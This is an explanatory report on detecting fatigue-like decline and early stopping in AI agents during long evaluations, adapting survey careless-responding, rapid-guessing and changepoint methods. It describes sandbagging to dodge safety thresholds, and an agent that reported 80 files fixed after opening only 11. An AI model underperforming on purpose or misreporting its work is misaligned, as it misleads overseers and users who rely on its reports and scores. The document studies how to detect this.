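# Detecting when an AI system stops trying partway through a long evaluation

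## What it means for an AI system to stop trying partway, and what a final score hides

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a task, grades the result and reports a score. The task for early language models was usually a single question, but evaluators now also set work that takes hours, such as repairing a large program or running the accounts of a simulated company. During a run that long, the system may work properly for a while and then do much less, skipping checks, guessing or handing in something half finished. This hardly ever happens with a single question. The final score comes out low, and readers will normally take it as a measure of what the system can do, although it partly reflects where the system stopped trying.

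Tests of people have the same weakness. People lose interest in long questionnaires and rush the end of exams that do not count, and psychologists and survey researchers have developed methods for detecting this. Few people have yet applied those methods to AI systems, and they may not work on language models.

### The parts of a long evaluation

The system under test is usually an *agent*, an AI model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools (a command line, a search engine, a database) and reading the results before taking the next step. The software around the model, called the *harness*, gives the model its tools, manages its memory and determines when a run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together, so a low score can come from either.

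A run's *trajectory*, also called a transcript or trace, is the record of every message, tool call and result. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may say at the end of a trajectory that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

Each run also has an *allowance*, a limit on the tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), minutes or money it may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) limited tool calls instead. They wrote 1,050 simulated business tasks, had a scripted solution complete each one, and counted its calls. The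 agent gets *R* + 0.5*A* calls, rounded up, where *R* is the number of calls the script made and *A* is the number of those that carried out business operations. If the script needed 200 calls, 120 of them business operations, the agent gets 260. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, limited money and hid the limit from the agents. An agent that doesn't know its limit cannot ration what it has, so the amount it leaves unused should be interpreted with caution.

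The last mechanism is *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and a long run overflows it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that near the limit, Claude Code, Codex CLI and most other common harnesses ask a model to summarise the work so far, discard the old context and continue from the summary. The threshold varies. McFadyen and colleagues compacted at 130,000 tokens, while Liu and colleagues waited until 200,000 in a system that could hold 480,000. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model in later steps unless the agent can look it up again with a tool.

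### A series of items and a single long task

Some long evaluations are exams, in which the system answers a series of separate items in one session. The items don't depend on each other, so an evaluator can shuffle them or ask any one alone in a fresh session. Performance can decline in this setting. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), models had to supply five facts in response to one request, and accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact to 30.1% on the fifth. But *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) followed six models through successive trials in a session and found no common trend. One version of Google's Gemma 3 got steadily worse, a larger version got better, and Llama 3.3 barely changed.

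Other evaluations are a single long task with many parts, which the evaluator cannot freely shuffle. In *SkillHorizon* one activity produces the documents that another needs, and activities compete for the same resources. A mistake at step 10 can ruin step 50 even if the agent works carefully on step 50.

On single long tasks, an agent can also appear to decline when its behavior hasn't changed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent that gets each step right with a constant probability *p*, independently of the others, and never repairs an error. Its chance of a flawless run of *t* steps is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. With *p* = 0.99, that is 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred, and it drops below one half at about 69 steps (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)). The agent fails far more often on long tasks than on short ones, even though it is as reliable at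 step 100 as at step 1. A success rate that falls as tasks get longer is therefore poor evidence that anything changed during a run. Detecting a change requires measuring performance at each step position.

### Effort as something an evaluator can count

Here, effort means three things that an evaluator can measure from a trajectory: how much of the work the agent attempted, how many checks it made on its own results, and how much of its allowance it used. Measuring them doesn't require any view about whether the software has an inner life. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files to review and fix. The tool reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11, or 14% of them.

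None of these counts is reliable on its own. An agent may leave most of its allowance unused because it solved the task quickly and correctly. An agent can also use its whole allowance without making progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites traces of coding agents that reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed. An agent therefore *stops early* when it submits a final answer while both required work and a usable part of its allowance remain. How much is "usable" is a judgment call. Liu and colleagues apply a strict version, singling out failed runs that finished less than a quarter of their goals with more than half the tool calls left. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents ended 66% of runs themselves on one research-engineering benchmark, but this does not by itself show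 that they left work unfinished.

An evaluator also doesn't need to consider feelings to judge whether an AI system tried. In a long philosophical tradition, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried, so a failure counts against the ability only if you did try. For an AI system, an evaluator can check whether its behaviour was directed at the task, for instance whether its answers change when the questions do. Tiredness also has no obvious place to build up, since the model's parameters stay fixed throughout an ordinary evaluation. By step 500, only the text in front of the model and the state of the task have changed. The term *fatigue-like decline* therefore means performance that worsens over a run, as a tired person's might, without any aim at a low score.

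### Two systems that both score 56%

Suppose, as an invented example, that two systems each answer 100 items in one session.

| | Right on items 1–60 | Right on items 61–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 48 (80%) | 8 (20%) | 56 |
| System B | about 34 (56%) | about 22 (56%) | 56 |

A leaderboard would show a tie, because adding up the right answers discards their order, and the difference is in the order. Chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference. If 56 right answers were scattered at random over 100 positions, the first 60 positions would hold 33.6 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. System A has 48, nearly six standard deviations above that average. This calculation assumes someone chose item 60 as the dividing line in advance. Searching the data for the best dividing line makes large gaps easier to find by luck.

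For System B, 56% is a fair estimate of its ability on items like these. For System A, the conclusion depends on whether the later items were harder. If the evaluator put the items in random order, so that late items are no harder than early ones, the first 60 answers suggest an ability of around 80%, give or take five points of sampling error, and the last 40 suggest that something changed during the session. Blind guessing among five answer options would give 20%, so those 40 answers would show no sign of the ability.

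The difference matters if a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system that scores above 70% on a test of dangerous skills. At 56%, neither system triggers the safeguards. For System A that is probably a mistake, because anyone who gives it the same questions in smaller batches may see it score 80%. But for a customer who needs all 100 items done in one sitting, 56% is the right number for both systems.

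If instead the last 40 items were much harder, System A may have made the same effort throughout. Its 56% would then be a reasonable average over an easy block and a hard one. The table would show the same drop whether the system stopped trying or the items got harder.

### What could cause a late drop

*Harder late items* are the most mundane explanation and the first to rule out. If the evaluation places difficult material towards the end, accuracy falls with position even though the system is working as before. *AMEL* (2026) shows how easily a fixed order can mislead. Models judged a batch that ran from clear approvals through doubtful cases to clear rejections, and the probability of a "no" rose from 0.07 at position 3 to 1.0 by position 14. The models could have locked into a pattern of refusal, or they could have been responding correctly, since the clear rejections began at position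 14. The study's author concedes that the design cannot separate the two. When the author mixed the order, the test found no significant drift.

An *exhausted allowance* means that the harness ends the run at its limit before the system reaches the remaining work, and the grader marks the missing parts as failures. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, scores rose by 11.9 percentage points on average, with wide variation between models. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations, a far larger allowance than usual raised scores by 0.3 points. Harness logs often record why a run ended, which makes this cause easier to spot than most. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), for example, sorted its unresolved runs into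 timeouts, which made up 79%, and a smaller group in which the agent quit.

*Loss of earlier information* means that instructions, results or plans from early in the run no longer guide later steps. Compaction may have dropped them from the summary, or they may still be in the context but have less effect. Accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the relevant facts remain in it, which *Slipstream* (2026) and other papers call context rot. These two causes can be hard to tell apart, and saving the full history does not always help. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, writing the old context to a file that the agent could consult did not consistently beat an ordinary summary.

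Sinha and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration that performance can fall over a run of equally hard steps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy fell as the turns went by. To find out why, they edited the history that the model could see. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the run itself lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers to the history, so a model's own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. The experiment used models from 2025, so its numbers should not be applied to current ones, but it does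 show that accuracy can decline without the items getting harder and without any intention to do worse.

*Learned early stopping* is a habit of finishing too soon that training has rewarded, with no intent to hide ability. Developers have an incentive to reward short outputs because long ones cost money. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that developers train models to be concise and that models pushed too far do less than users asked. This is an informed opinion rather than an experimental result. A possible example is what Anthropic calls "context anxiety" in a post on harness design: some models start wrapping up work prematurely as they near the apparent limit of their context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction was not enough to fix it. The later Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing it, which suggests that the tendency comes from training, though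 that is a guess.

*Sandbagging* is deliberate performance below one's ability on an evaluation. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains the concern that a system could avoid safety rules based on test results by hiding a skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) distinguishes strategic underperformance, where a system reasons that doing badly will serve some other goal, from the simpler case of a model that researchers have trained to do badly unless its input contains a password. Neither definition requires the poor performance to start at the first item, so a system that answers honestly through item 60 of a 100-item test and then deliberately does badly would be sandbagging on the last 40.

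Loss of earlier information and learned early stopping both count as fatigue-like decline, and each can contribute to the other. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that after compaction discards information, agents often redo earlier work until they use up their allowance. The harness will log that run as a timeout, and a larger allowance might only lead to more repetition.

An evaluator who suspects a late drop therefore needs to find out when the behaviour changed and why. The sequence of right and wrong answers may be enough to show when it changed, given enough items and careful statistics. But all five causes can produce System A's row in the table, so explaining the change requires the trajectory or new runs in which the evaluator alters one condition at a time.

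## How surveys and timed tests detect people who stop making an effort

Survey researchers have long had to detect half-hearted answers using little more than the answers themselves and response times. They call the problem *careless responding*, which means giving answers that aren't based on the content of the questions. A bored respondent may tick the same box all the way down a page, tick boxes haphazardly, or skim a question and guess at the rest. In *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025) estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses are notably careless, and they suspect that far more people are careless for part of a survey. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) reports that published estimates range from 3% to 46%. Researchers can't observe attention directly, so each estimate depends on which symptom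 they chose to count.

Careless answers distort survey results even though most survey questions have no right answer. People who answer carelessly tend to score near the middle of a scale. If most workers like their jobs and average well above 4 on a seven-point scale, careless colleagues pull the overall average down towards 4, and the employer concludes staff are less satisfied than they are.

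### Planted questions

An *attention check* is a question planted in a survey that anyone who reads it will answer in a known way. Some checks are bogus items, which are statements that are false for everybody, such as "I work 14 months in a year". Others are instructed items, which tell the respondent what to choose, such as "For this item, please select slightly agree". Researchers spread several checks through the survey and count the wrong answers.

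Careless respondents can pass attention checks by luck. On a six-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement, three of the six options count as disagreeing, so someone answering at random passes a bogus item half the time. They pass an instructed item only one time in six, because only one option is right. A check also tests attention only at the point where it appears, which is a bigger weakness for detecting a late decline. A respondent who reads the first 40 questions and ignores the last 20 will pass every check in the first 40.

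Checks also flag careful people. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which some respondents read such items aloud and still didn't give the expected answer. A check may also affect answers to nearby questions. Ertuna and colleagues gave 1,112 Turkish university students a paper questionnaire with one instructed item near the middle, which 126 of them (11.33%) got wrong. Removing those 126 people had an unusually large effect on the results for the next question. The researchers offer such an effect only as a hypothesis to follow up, but it is a reason not to assume planted questions are harmless.

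### Consistency, uniformity and speed

The remaining indicators need no extra questions. Consistency indices work because surveys often ask nearly the same thing twice. *Psychometric synonyms* are pairs of questions whose answers correlate strongly across the whole sample, typically above 0.6. For each respondent, the researcher computes the correlation between the first and second answers across all the pairs. In an invented example, someone who answers three pairs with (6, 5), (2, 1) and (4, 4) has a correlation of 0.96. Someone who answers (6, 2), (2, 5) and (4, 4) has a correlation of −0.98 and was probably not reading. Three pairs is the bare minimum, and more are better. *Psychometric antonyms* are pairs of opposites, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", for which a careful person's correlation should be strongly negative. To measure *personal reliability*, the researcher splits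 each trait's scale into two halves, scores both, and checks whether the person's half-scores agree across traits.

These indices work poorly on people who tick the same box throughout. Their identical answers agree with each other, and the correlation between two lists of answers is undefined if either list never varies.

A related group of indices compares each person with everybody else. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a whole set of answers lies from the average set, allowing for how answers usually go together. It misses people who stay near the middle options, because their answers look normal. Another index counts Guttman errors, which in an exam are pairs of items where someone gets the harder one right and the easier one wrong. A few of these errors are normal, but a large number is a sign that something other than ability is producing the answers.

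Uniformity indices detect people who give the same answer, or nearly the same answer, to every question. *Longstring* is the longest run of identical answers. *Response variability* is the standard deviation of one person's answers, and Bowling and colleagues give an example on a five-point scale. Twenty answers of "strongly disagree" have a standard deviation of 0. Changing one of them to "disagree" shortens the longest run, but the standard deviation is still only 0.22, and strict alternation between the two options gives 0.51. The maximum is 2.05. Neither index detects random answering, and someone who repeats 1-2-3-4-5 down the page has a standard deviation of about 1.45, which looks like normal variation. Honest people can also give uniform answers. A cheerful person may strongly agree with ten cheerful statements in a row, so the indices are meaningful only across questions on different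 subjects or with reversed wording.

Response time can help detect carelessness without assuming any particular pattern of answers. A common rule flags a page as careless if the respondent averaged less than two seconds per question. Timing each page also shows roughly where the respondent rushed. Total time doesn't, and it may look normal if someone rushes through half the survey and then takes a break. Neither measure detects slow carelessness, such as when someone ticks boxes while watching television.

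### Experiments in which the truth was known

In an ordinary survey, researchers don't know who answered carelessly, so they can't check whether an index of carelessness is accurate. They can get around this by telling some participants to answer carelessly. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments that did this, and one of the conditions resembles a system that stops trying partway through an evaluation.

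In the first experiment, 357 German-speaking conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor playing a candidate for non-commissioned officer, then rated his personality on 60 statements. A random third of them answered carefully. Another third had instructions to act as though they had no interest in the survey and to finish as fast as possible without the detection methods catching them. The last group answered the first 66% of the items carefully and only then switched to the careless instructions. The second experiment repeated this with 341 conscripts and with statements that all pointed the same way. Two more used 481 online workers each, who described their own personalities twice, the first time honestly and the second time under one of the instructions. (The researchers dropped a further experiment because the instructions hadn't worked.)

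Goldammer and colleagues report accuracy as the area under a curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen careless set of answers looks more suspicious on the index than a randomly chosen careful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect index gives 1. The table gives each index's range over the four experiments, with "chance" where the index did no better than random guessing in at least one.

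| Indicator | Careless in the last third only | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reliability (averaged over many random splits) | 0.77–0.86 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77–0.88 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Psychometric synonyms | 0.76–0.85 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Psychometric antonyms | 0.71–0.80 | 0.81–0.90 |
| Average response time | chance–0.69 | 0.85–0.92 |
| Longstring | chance–0.59 | chance–0.70 |
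| Response variability | chance | chance–0.66 |
| Three bogus items (two experiments) | 0.62–0.66 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Eight bogus items (one experiment) | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Eight instructed items (one experiment) | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Response time is very good at detecting people who were careless throughout a survey, but poor at detecting those who gave up late. The researchers averaged it over the whole survey, which dilutes a late change. Someone who spends six seconds on each of the first 40 questions and two seconds on each of the last 20 averages 4.7 seconds, about the same as someone who reads quickly but carefully. Goldammer and colleagues suggest that timing each question separately might work better. Consistency is better at detecting people who gave up late, perhaps because a few contradictions are enough to make an otherwise consistent set of answers look inconsistent.

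The uniformity indices did poorly partly because of the instructions. The conscripts were trying to avoid detection, and ticking one box 60 times is the most obvious way to get caught. Real survey-takers who don't care about detection may do it more often.

Detection seems to depend heavily on the number of bogus items planted in the survey. A rough calculation shows why three are too few to detect late carelessness. Suppose a person is careless for one third of the survey and agrees or disagrees at random during that part. Each bogus item has a one-in-three chance of appearing there and, if it does, a one-in-two chance of exposing the person, or one in six overall. At least one of three items will therefore expose the person 42% of the time (1 − (5/6)<sup>3</sup>), against 77% for eight. The measured rates were lower. With the threshold set so that 5% of careful people were wrongly flagged,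 three bogus items caught 35% of the late quitters in the first experiment and 12% in the second, while eight caught 58% in the third. The third experiment also used different people and a different task, so the number of items may not explain the whole improvement.

Combining all the effective indirect indices worked better than using any one of them. At the same 5% false positive rate, the combination caught 69% of the late quitters in the first experiment and 51% in the second. If 100 of 1,000 respondents gave up late, a 69% detection rate would flag 69 of them along with 45 of the 900 careful respondents, so about four in ten flagged respondents would be careful ones.

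Even that is probably too optimistic. In one of the online experiments the combination caught every late quitter with almost no false alarms, while in the other it caught 61%. That gap suggests overfitting, since the researchers appear to have fitted the combination and measured its accuracy on the same answers. For the measures that compare a person with everybody else, they also took the norm from people they knew to be careful, which nobody running a real survey can do. They acknowledge that people told to act careless may not behave like people who are actually bored. Computer-generated careless answers are an even worse test, since earlier work they cite found much higher detection rates for simulated random answers than for answers from people told to be careless.

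How well these methods work also depends on the questionnaire. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, trained several kinds of model to spot inattentive people in nine real survey datasets without labelled examples. The survey's design mattered more than the model's sophistication. Where many questions overlapped in content, even simple linear models reliably separated attentive from inattentive respondents. This suggests that an AI benchmark that tests each thing only once would provide very little data for consistency indices.

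### Whether people get more careless as a survey goes on

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, ran a web survey with its blocks of questions in random order, so the late questions were no more tedious than the early ones. People gave faster, shorter and more uniform answers to the same questions when they appeared near the end than near the beginning. Bowling, Gibson and colleagues (2020), in *Will the Questions Ever End?*, asked whether there is a point in a questionnaire at which people start responding carelessly. Across two studies, the first with 358 participants, they reported that individuals became more careless as they worked through the questionnaire.

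Two of the same researchers later found much less cause for concern. In *Stop With the Questions Already!*, Bowling, Gibson and DeSimone (2022) ran two studies, with 244 and 461 participants, that randomly placed a block of target questions at the start or end of a questionnaire with more than 300 items. Each participant also recruited someone who knew them well, usually a romantic partner in the second study, to describe them independently. If people had stopped reading by the end, their late answers should have matched these descriptions less well. The target questions performed about equally well in both positions.

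Both results can be right. Galesic and Bosnjak measured how people answered, while the later experiments measured the quality of the answers, and answers can get quicker without getting worse because practice alone speeds people up. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes 706 adults who answered the same kind of short survey up to 42 times in a week. Response times fell by 32%, and most of the drop came in the first nine surveys, which looks more like learning the format than losing interest. In another study cited in the paper, the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 surveys. That rise would have little effect on the average response time, but it could mean that a small group had stopped reading.

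Steadily faster answers are weak evidence of lost effort, and a long questionnaire doesn't guarantee a decline. The 2022 experiments are the better test of whether late answers can still be useful on average. Some individuals may still have quit, and finding where one person quit takes different methods from comparing the averages of two groups.

### Timing people on tests of ability

Ability tests are closer to AI evaluations than surveys are, because their questions have right answers. The relevant ones are low-stakes tests, whose results don't affect the person taking them, such as PISA, the international comparison of school pupils. Some pupils glance at a question, click an option and move on, which researchers call *rapid guessing*. They call reading the question and working on it *solution behaviour*. Reported rates of rapid guessing range from under 1% to nearly 20% of answers, according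 to *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026).

In 2005 the psychologists Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a simple measure of how much of a test somebody took seriously. Give each question *j* a time threshold *T*<sub>*j*</sub>. If person *i* spent at least that long on it, set *SB*<sub>*ij*</sub> to 1, and otherwise to 0. *Response-time effort* is the average over all *J* questions:

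*RTE*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*SB*<sub>*i*1</sub> + *SB*<sub>*i*2</sub> + … + *SB*<sub>*iJ*</sub>) / *J*

A pupil who rushes 6 of 40 questions has a response-time effort of 34/40, or 0.85. Researchers often treat anyone at or below 0.9 as disengaged, on the grounds that ability estimates become badly distorted once more than a tenth of the answers are rapid guesses. Like a final score, though, this measure doesn't show when the pupil stopped trying. Six rushed answers give 0.85 whether they are scattered through the test or all at the end. Finding where effort stopped requires keeping the score for each question (0 if rushed, 1 if not) in order.

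The results depend on the threshold, the response time below which an answer counts as a guess. The simplest choice is one fixed time for all questions, but this ignores that a question with a page of reading takes longer than a one-line sum. Another method is to plot the response times for each question, look for a small hump from guessers and a larger one from people who tried to solve it, and put the threshold where the two meet. This takes judgement, so two people may choose different thresholds, and some questions are so quick to solve that there is only one hump.

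*Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* (Deribo, Goldhammer and Kroehne, 2022) uses a third rule, which sets the threshold at 10% of the mean time people spent on the question, up to a maximum of ten seconds. If a question takes 45 seconds on average, any answer given in under 4.5 seconds counts as a rapid guess. If it takes 150 seconds, the threshold is 10 seconds rather than 15. The rule is deliberately cautious and misses some guessers to avoid misclassifying people who worked quickly.

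*Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* (Sideridis and Alahmadi, 2022) describes a rule that counts the fastest tenth of answers to a question as rapid. This labels about 10% of answers as guesses even if everybody tried hard. The similar-sounding rule that sets the threshold at 10% of the mean time may flag nobody.

### Why accuracy near chance matters

A short response time isn't enough to show that someone guessed, because people who know the answer can also respond quickly. Guessing becomes a convincing explanation when the accuracy of the fast answers is close to chance. With five options, people who answer without reading the question should be right about 20% of the time, however able they are. Suppose that on some set of questions, 70% of the slow answers are right, but only 42 of the 200 fastest, or 21%. People who knew the answers at a glance would have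 done far better. The sampling error on 200 guesses is about three percentage points, so 21% fits blind guessing very well. The most useful comparison is with slower answers from the same people, since otherwise the fast group might just contain weaker pupils.

Slow answers with 20% accuracy would most likely mean that the questions were too hard. Speed and chance-level accuracy point to low effort only when they occur together. This inference works only for a batch of answers, because a single fast correct answer could come from either knowledge or a lucky guess, with no way to tell which.

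Guessers' accuracy can also differ from one divided by the number of options. Deribo and colleagues cite research in which rapid guessers chose more by an option's position on the screen than by whether it was correct. On five-option questions, guessers who favour the first option will score below 20% if the right answer is rarely there. Sideridis and Alahmadi add that guesses can be informed. An able person who rules out two wrong options has a one-in-three chance, while a weaker one may be drawn to a plausible wrong answer and score below chance.

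### Leaving the guesses out of the score

If rapid guesses carry no information about ability, an obvious fix is to ignore them. *Effort-moderated scoring* does this with a formula for the probability *P* that a person answers a question correctly:

*P* = *SB* × *P*<sub>work</sub> + (1 − *SB*) × *g*

Here *SB* is the 0-or-1 indicator from before, *g* is the chance of a lucky guess, and *P*<sub>work</sub> comes from an ordinary test model. The simplest such model sets it to 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>), where *θ* is the person's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, so a person whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. The chance of a correct answer is *P*<sub>work</sub> when the person works (*SB* = 1) and *g* when the person guesses (*SB* = 0). Because *g* doesn't depend on *θ*, a guess multiplies the likelihood by the same factor at every ability level, so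 it affects the ability estimate no more than a missing answer would.

In an invented example, a pupil faces 40 equally hard questions with five options each. She works on 30 and gets 24 right, then rushes the other 10 and gets 2 right. Her ordinary score is 26 out of 40, or 65%. Effort-moderated scoring counts only the 30 questions she worked on, which gives her 80%. On the model's scale, with the difficulty set to zero, her estimated ability rises from 0.62 to 1.39. The new estimate is somewhat less precise because it uses 30 answers instead of 40.

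Correcting for rapid guessing can change a study's conclusions. Welling and colleagues cite a study of PISA in which boys guessed rapidly more often than girls of the same ability. Accounting for this moved the gender gap in favour of boys, by up to 36% of a standard deviation in mathematics and 40% in science. Welling and colleagues also ran simulations comparing several ways of handling rapid guesses when estimating differences between groups. Removing the individual guesses worked well, with or without an extra adjustment for each person's overall effort. Adjusting only for overall effort wasn't enough, because it doesn't identify which answers were guesses.

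The method assumes that guessing is unrelated to a pupil's ability or a question's difficulty. This is often false, because weaker pupils guess more and harder questions attract more guesses. Suppose the pupil above rushed those ten questions because she had never studied the topic and knew she couldn't answer them. She would have got few of them right however hard she tried, so 80% overstates what she knows. Similarly, if an AI system gave up only on the parts of a task it couldn't do, leaving those parts out of its score would overstate its ability.

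### Objections to relying on the clock

A fast answer may come from someone who has given up or from what Sideridis and Alahmadi call "superb knowledge", and a slow one may come from care or a wandering mind. How much this matters depends on the question. If nobody can solve it in under a minute and guessers take one to three seconds, response time separates the two groups almost perfectly. If some people can solve it in two seconds, their times overlap with those of guessers, and a stricter threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Rapid guessing is also only one kind of low effort, so a person who daydreams for a minute before answering each question at random still gets a perfect response-time effort score.

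These methods also aren't designed to detect people who want a particular result. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* excludes from its definition of carelessness anyone who answers to create a certain image, such as a patient who fakes symptoms. Someone who fails on purpose may read every question closely and take plenty of time to answer.

Many researchers delete the respondents flagged as careless, which is safe only if carelessness is unrelated to what the survey measures. But Ulitzsch and colleagues point to evidence that carelessness varies with personality and education. Deleting careless respondents from a study of conscientiousness, for example, will probably leave a sample more conscientious than the population it came from. Deletion also discards good data, because people who are careless near the end of a long questionnaire have often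 answered the beginning properly.

Ulitzsch and colleagues prefer to model careful and careless answering together. Their model estimates how likely each answer is to be careless instead of applying a fixed threshold, so it can allow for careful answers that are fast and careless ones that are slow. It also allows a person's attention to vary between questions, and carelessness to be related to the trait being measured. Welling and colleagues explain that such models are less common than a simple threshold because they need large samples and a lot of computation, sometimes fail to converge, and depend on assumptions about how response times are distributed.

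## Finding the point at which behaviour changes

Most indices of careless responding give each person one score for a whole questionnaire, so they can't show when the person stopped trying. To find that out, researchers look for a *changepoint*, the position in a sequence where its statistical behaviour shifts. The simplest methods need only a list of right and wrong answers in the order they were given.

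### A worked case

Suppose someone answers 40 items and gets 20 of the first 24 right (83%) but only 4 of the last 16 (25%), for an overall rate of 60%. The chance of a right answer may have been 60% throughout, with the right answers happening to fall early, or it may have been 83% for the first 24 items and 25% after that.

Each explanation gives some probability to the answers that actually occurred. This probability is the explanation's *likelihood*. Likelihoods are tiny numbers, so statisticians work with their natural logarithms:

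Constant rate: 24 ln(0.6) + 16 ln(0.4) = −26.92

Change after item 24: 20 ln(20/24) + 4 ln(4/24) + 4 ln(4/16) + 12 ln(12/16) = −19.81

The *likelihood-ratio statistic* is twice the difference, or about 14.2. These answers are about 1,200 times more probable if the rate changed from 83% to 25% after item 24 than if it stayed at 60%.

This is less decisive than it sounds, because an explanation with two adjustable rates always fits at least as well as one with a single rate. The statistic is therefore usually above zero even when nothing has changed. The *critical value* is the level it must exceed for luck to be an implausible explanation. If someone had picked item 24 before seeing any answers, the usual critical value would be 3.84, which the statistic exceeds by luck alone about 5% of the time.

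### Why a search needs a higher critical value

Usually nobody knows in advance where the change might be. A sequence of 40 answers can be split in 39 places, and the natural approach is to test every split and keep the largest statistic, which creates 39 chances for a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 86%. Neighbouring splits share nearly all their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

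To find a suitable critical value, the evaluator shuffles the 40 results into random order, computes the statistic at all 39 splits, records the largest value, and repeats this several thousand times. Every shuffle contains the same 24 right and 16 wrong answers, so the recorded values show how large the maximum gets when the order means nothing. The critical value is the number that only 5% of the recorded values exceed. In the worked case, about one shuffle in 3,000 puts 20 or more of the right answers in the first 24 places. Other shuffles will reach 14.2 at a different split, so every shuffle needs the full search.

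Shuffling can be slow for long tests, as Yu and Cheng (2020) note in *A Comprehensive Review and Comparison of CUSUM and Change-Point-Analysis Methods*. They simulated 10,000 people whose behaviour never changed and took the critical values from the results. For the likelihood-ratio statistic at a 5% false positive rate, these were 8.09 for 40 items, 8.48 for 60 and 8.87 for 80. D'Angelo (2025), in *Testing for a General Changepoint in Medical and Psychometric Studies*, uses a published value of 8.85 and searches only the middle 70% of the sequence, because a rate estimated from the first three or four answers is unstable. Both sets of values assume items of varying difficulty, so they are only a guide here. In the worked case, the split after item 24 gives a statistic of 14.2, so the largest statistic among the splits searched is at least that high, well above all of these critical values.

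Shuffling assumes that one answer doesn't affect the next, which may be false for language models. Sinha and colleagues found that a model's own mistakes made further mistakes more likely, which would bunch its errors together. Bunched errors look like a changepoint more often than shuffled ones do, so the real false positive rate could be higher than 5%.

### When the later items are harder

Harder items late in the evaluation could also produce a significant result, with the same statistic of 14.2, even if the system's effort never dropped. Shuffling the results can't distinguish between these causes, because it also breaks up the order of difficulty.

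One remedy is to compare each answer with the result expected given the item's difficulty. A *residual* is the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the probability that a person of this ability gets the item right. The table sums the residuals for the worked case under three invented assumptions about difficulty.

| Expected accuracy on items 1–24, then 25–40 | Expected right answers | Actual minus expected |
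|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 60% | 14.4, then 9.6 | +5.6, then −5.6 |
| 80%, then 55% | 19.2, then 8.8 | +0.8, then −4.8 |
| 83%, then 25% | 20, then 4 | 0, then 0 |

In the last row, difficulty explains the whole drop. In the middle row, it explains part of the drop and leaves a shortfall of 4.8 answers, or about 2.4 standard deviations. That is suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence than the raw scores seemed to provide. Yu and Cheng's version of the likelihood-ratio test also accounts for item difficulty. It estimates the person's ability separately before and after each split, given the difficulty of the items on each side, and tests whether the two abilities differ.

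Questionnaires have no right answers, so they need a different kind of residual. In 2019 Yu and Cheng proposed a method for detecting when someone starts answering a questionnaire at random partway through. It predicts each answer from the person's other answers and looks for the split at which the average size of the residuals, ignoring sign, changes most. Random answers will be higher than predicted on some questions and lower on others, so averaging the signed residuals could hide the change.

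These adjustments depend on accurate difficulty estimates. If the people whose answers supplied the estimates also made less effort towards the end, the late items will look harder than they are, and the adjustment will hide the decline it should reveal. The same could happen with an AI benchmark if developers estimated difficulty from models that all answered the items in the same order.

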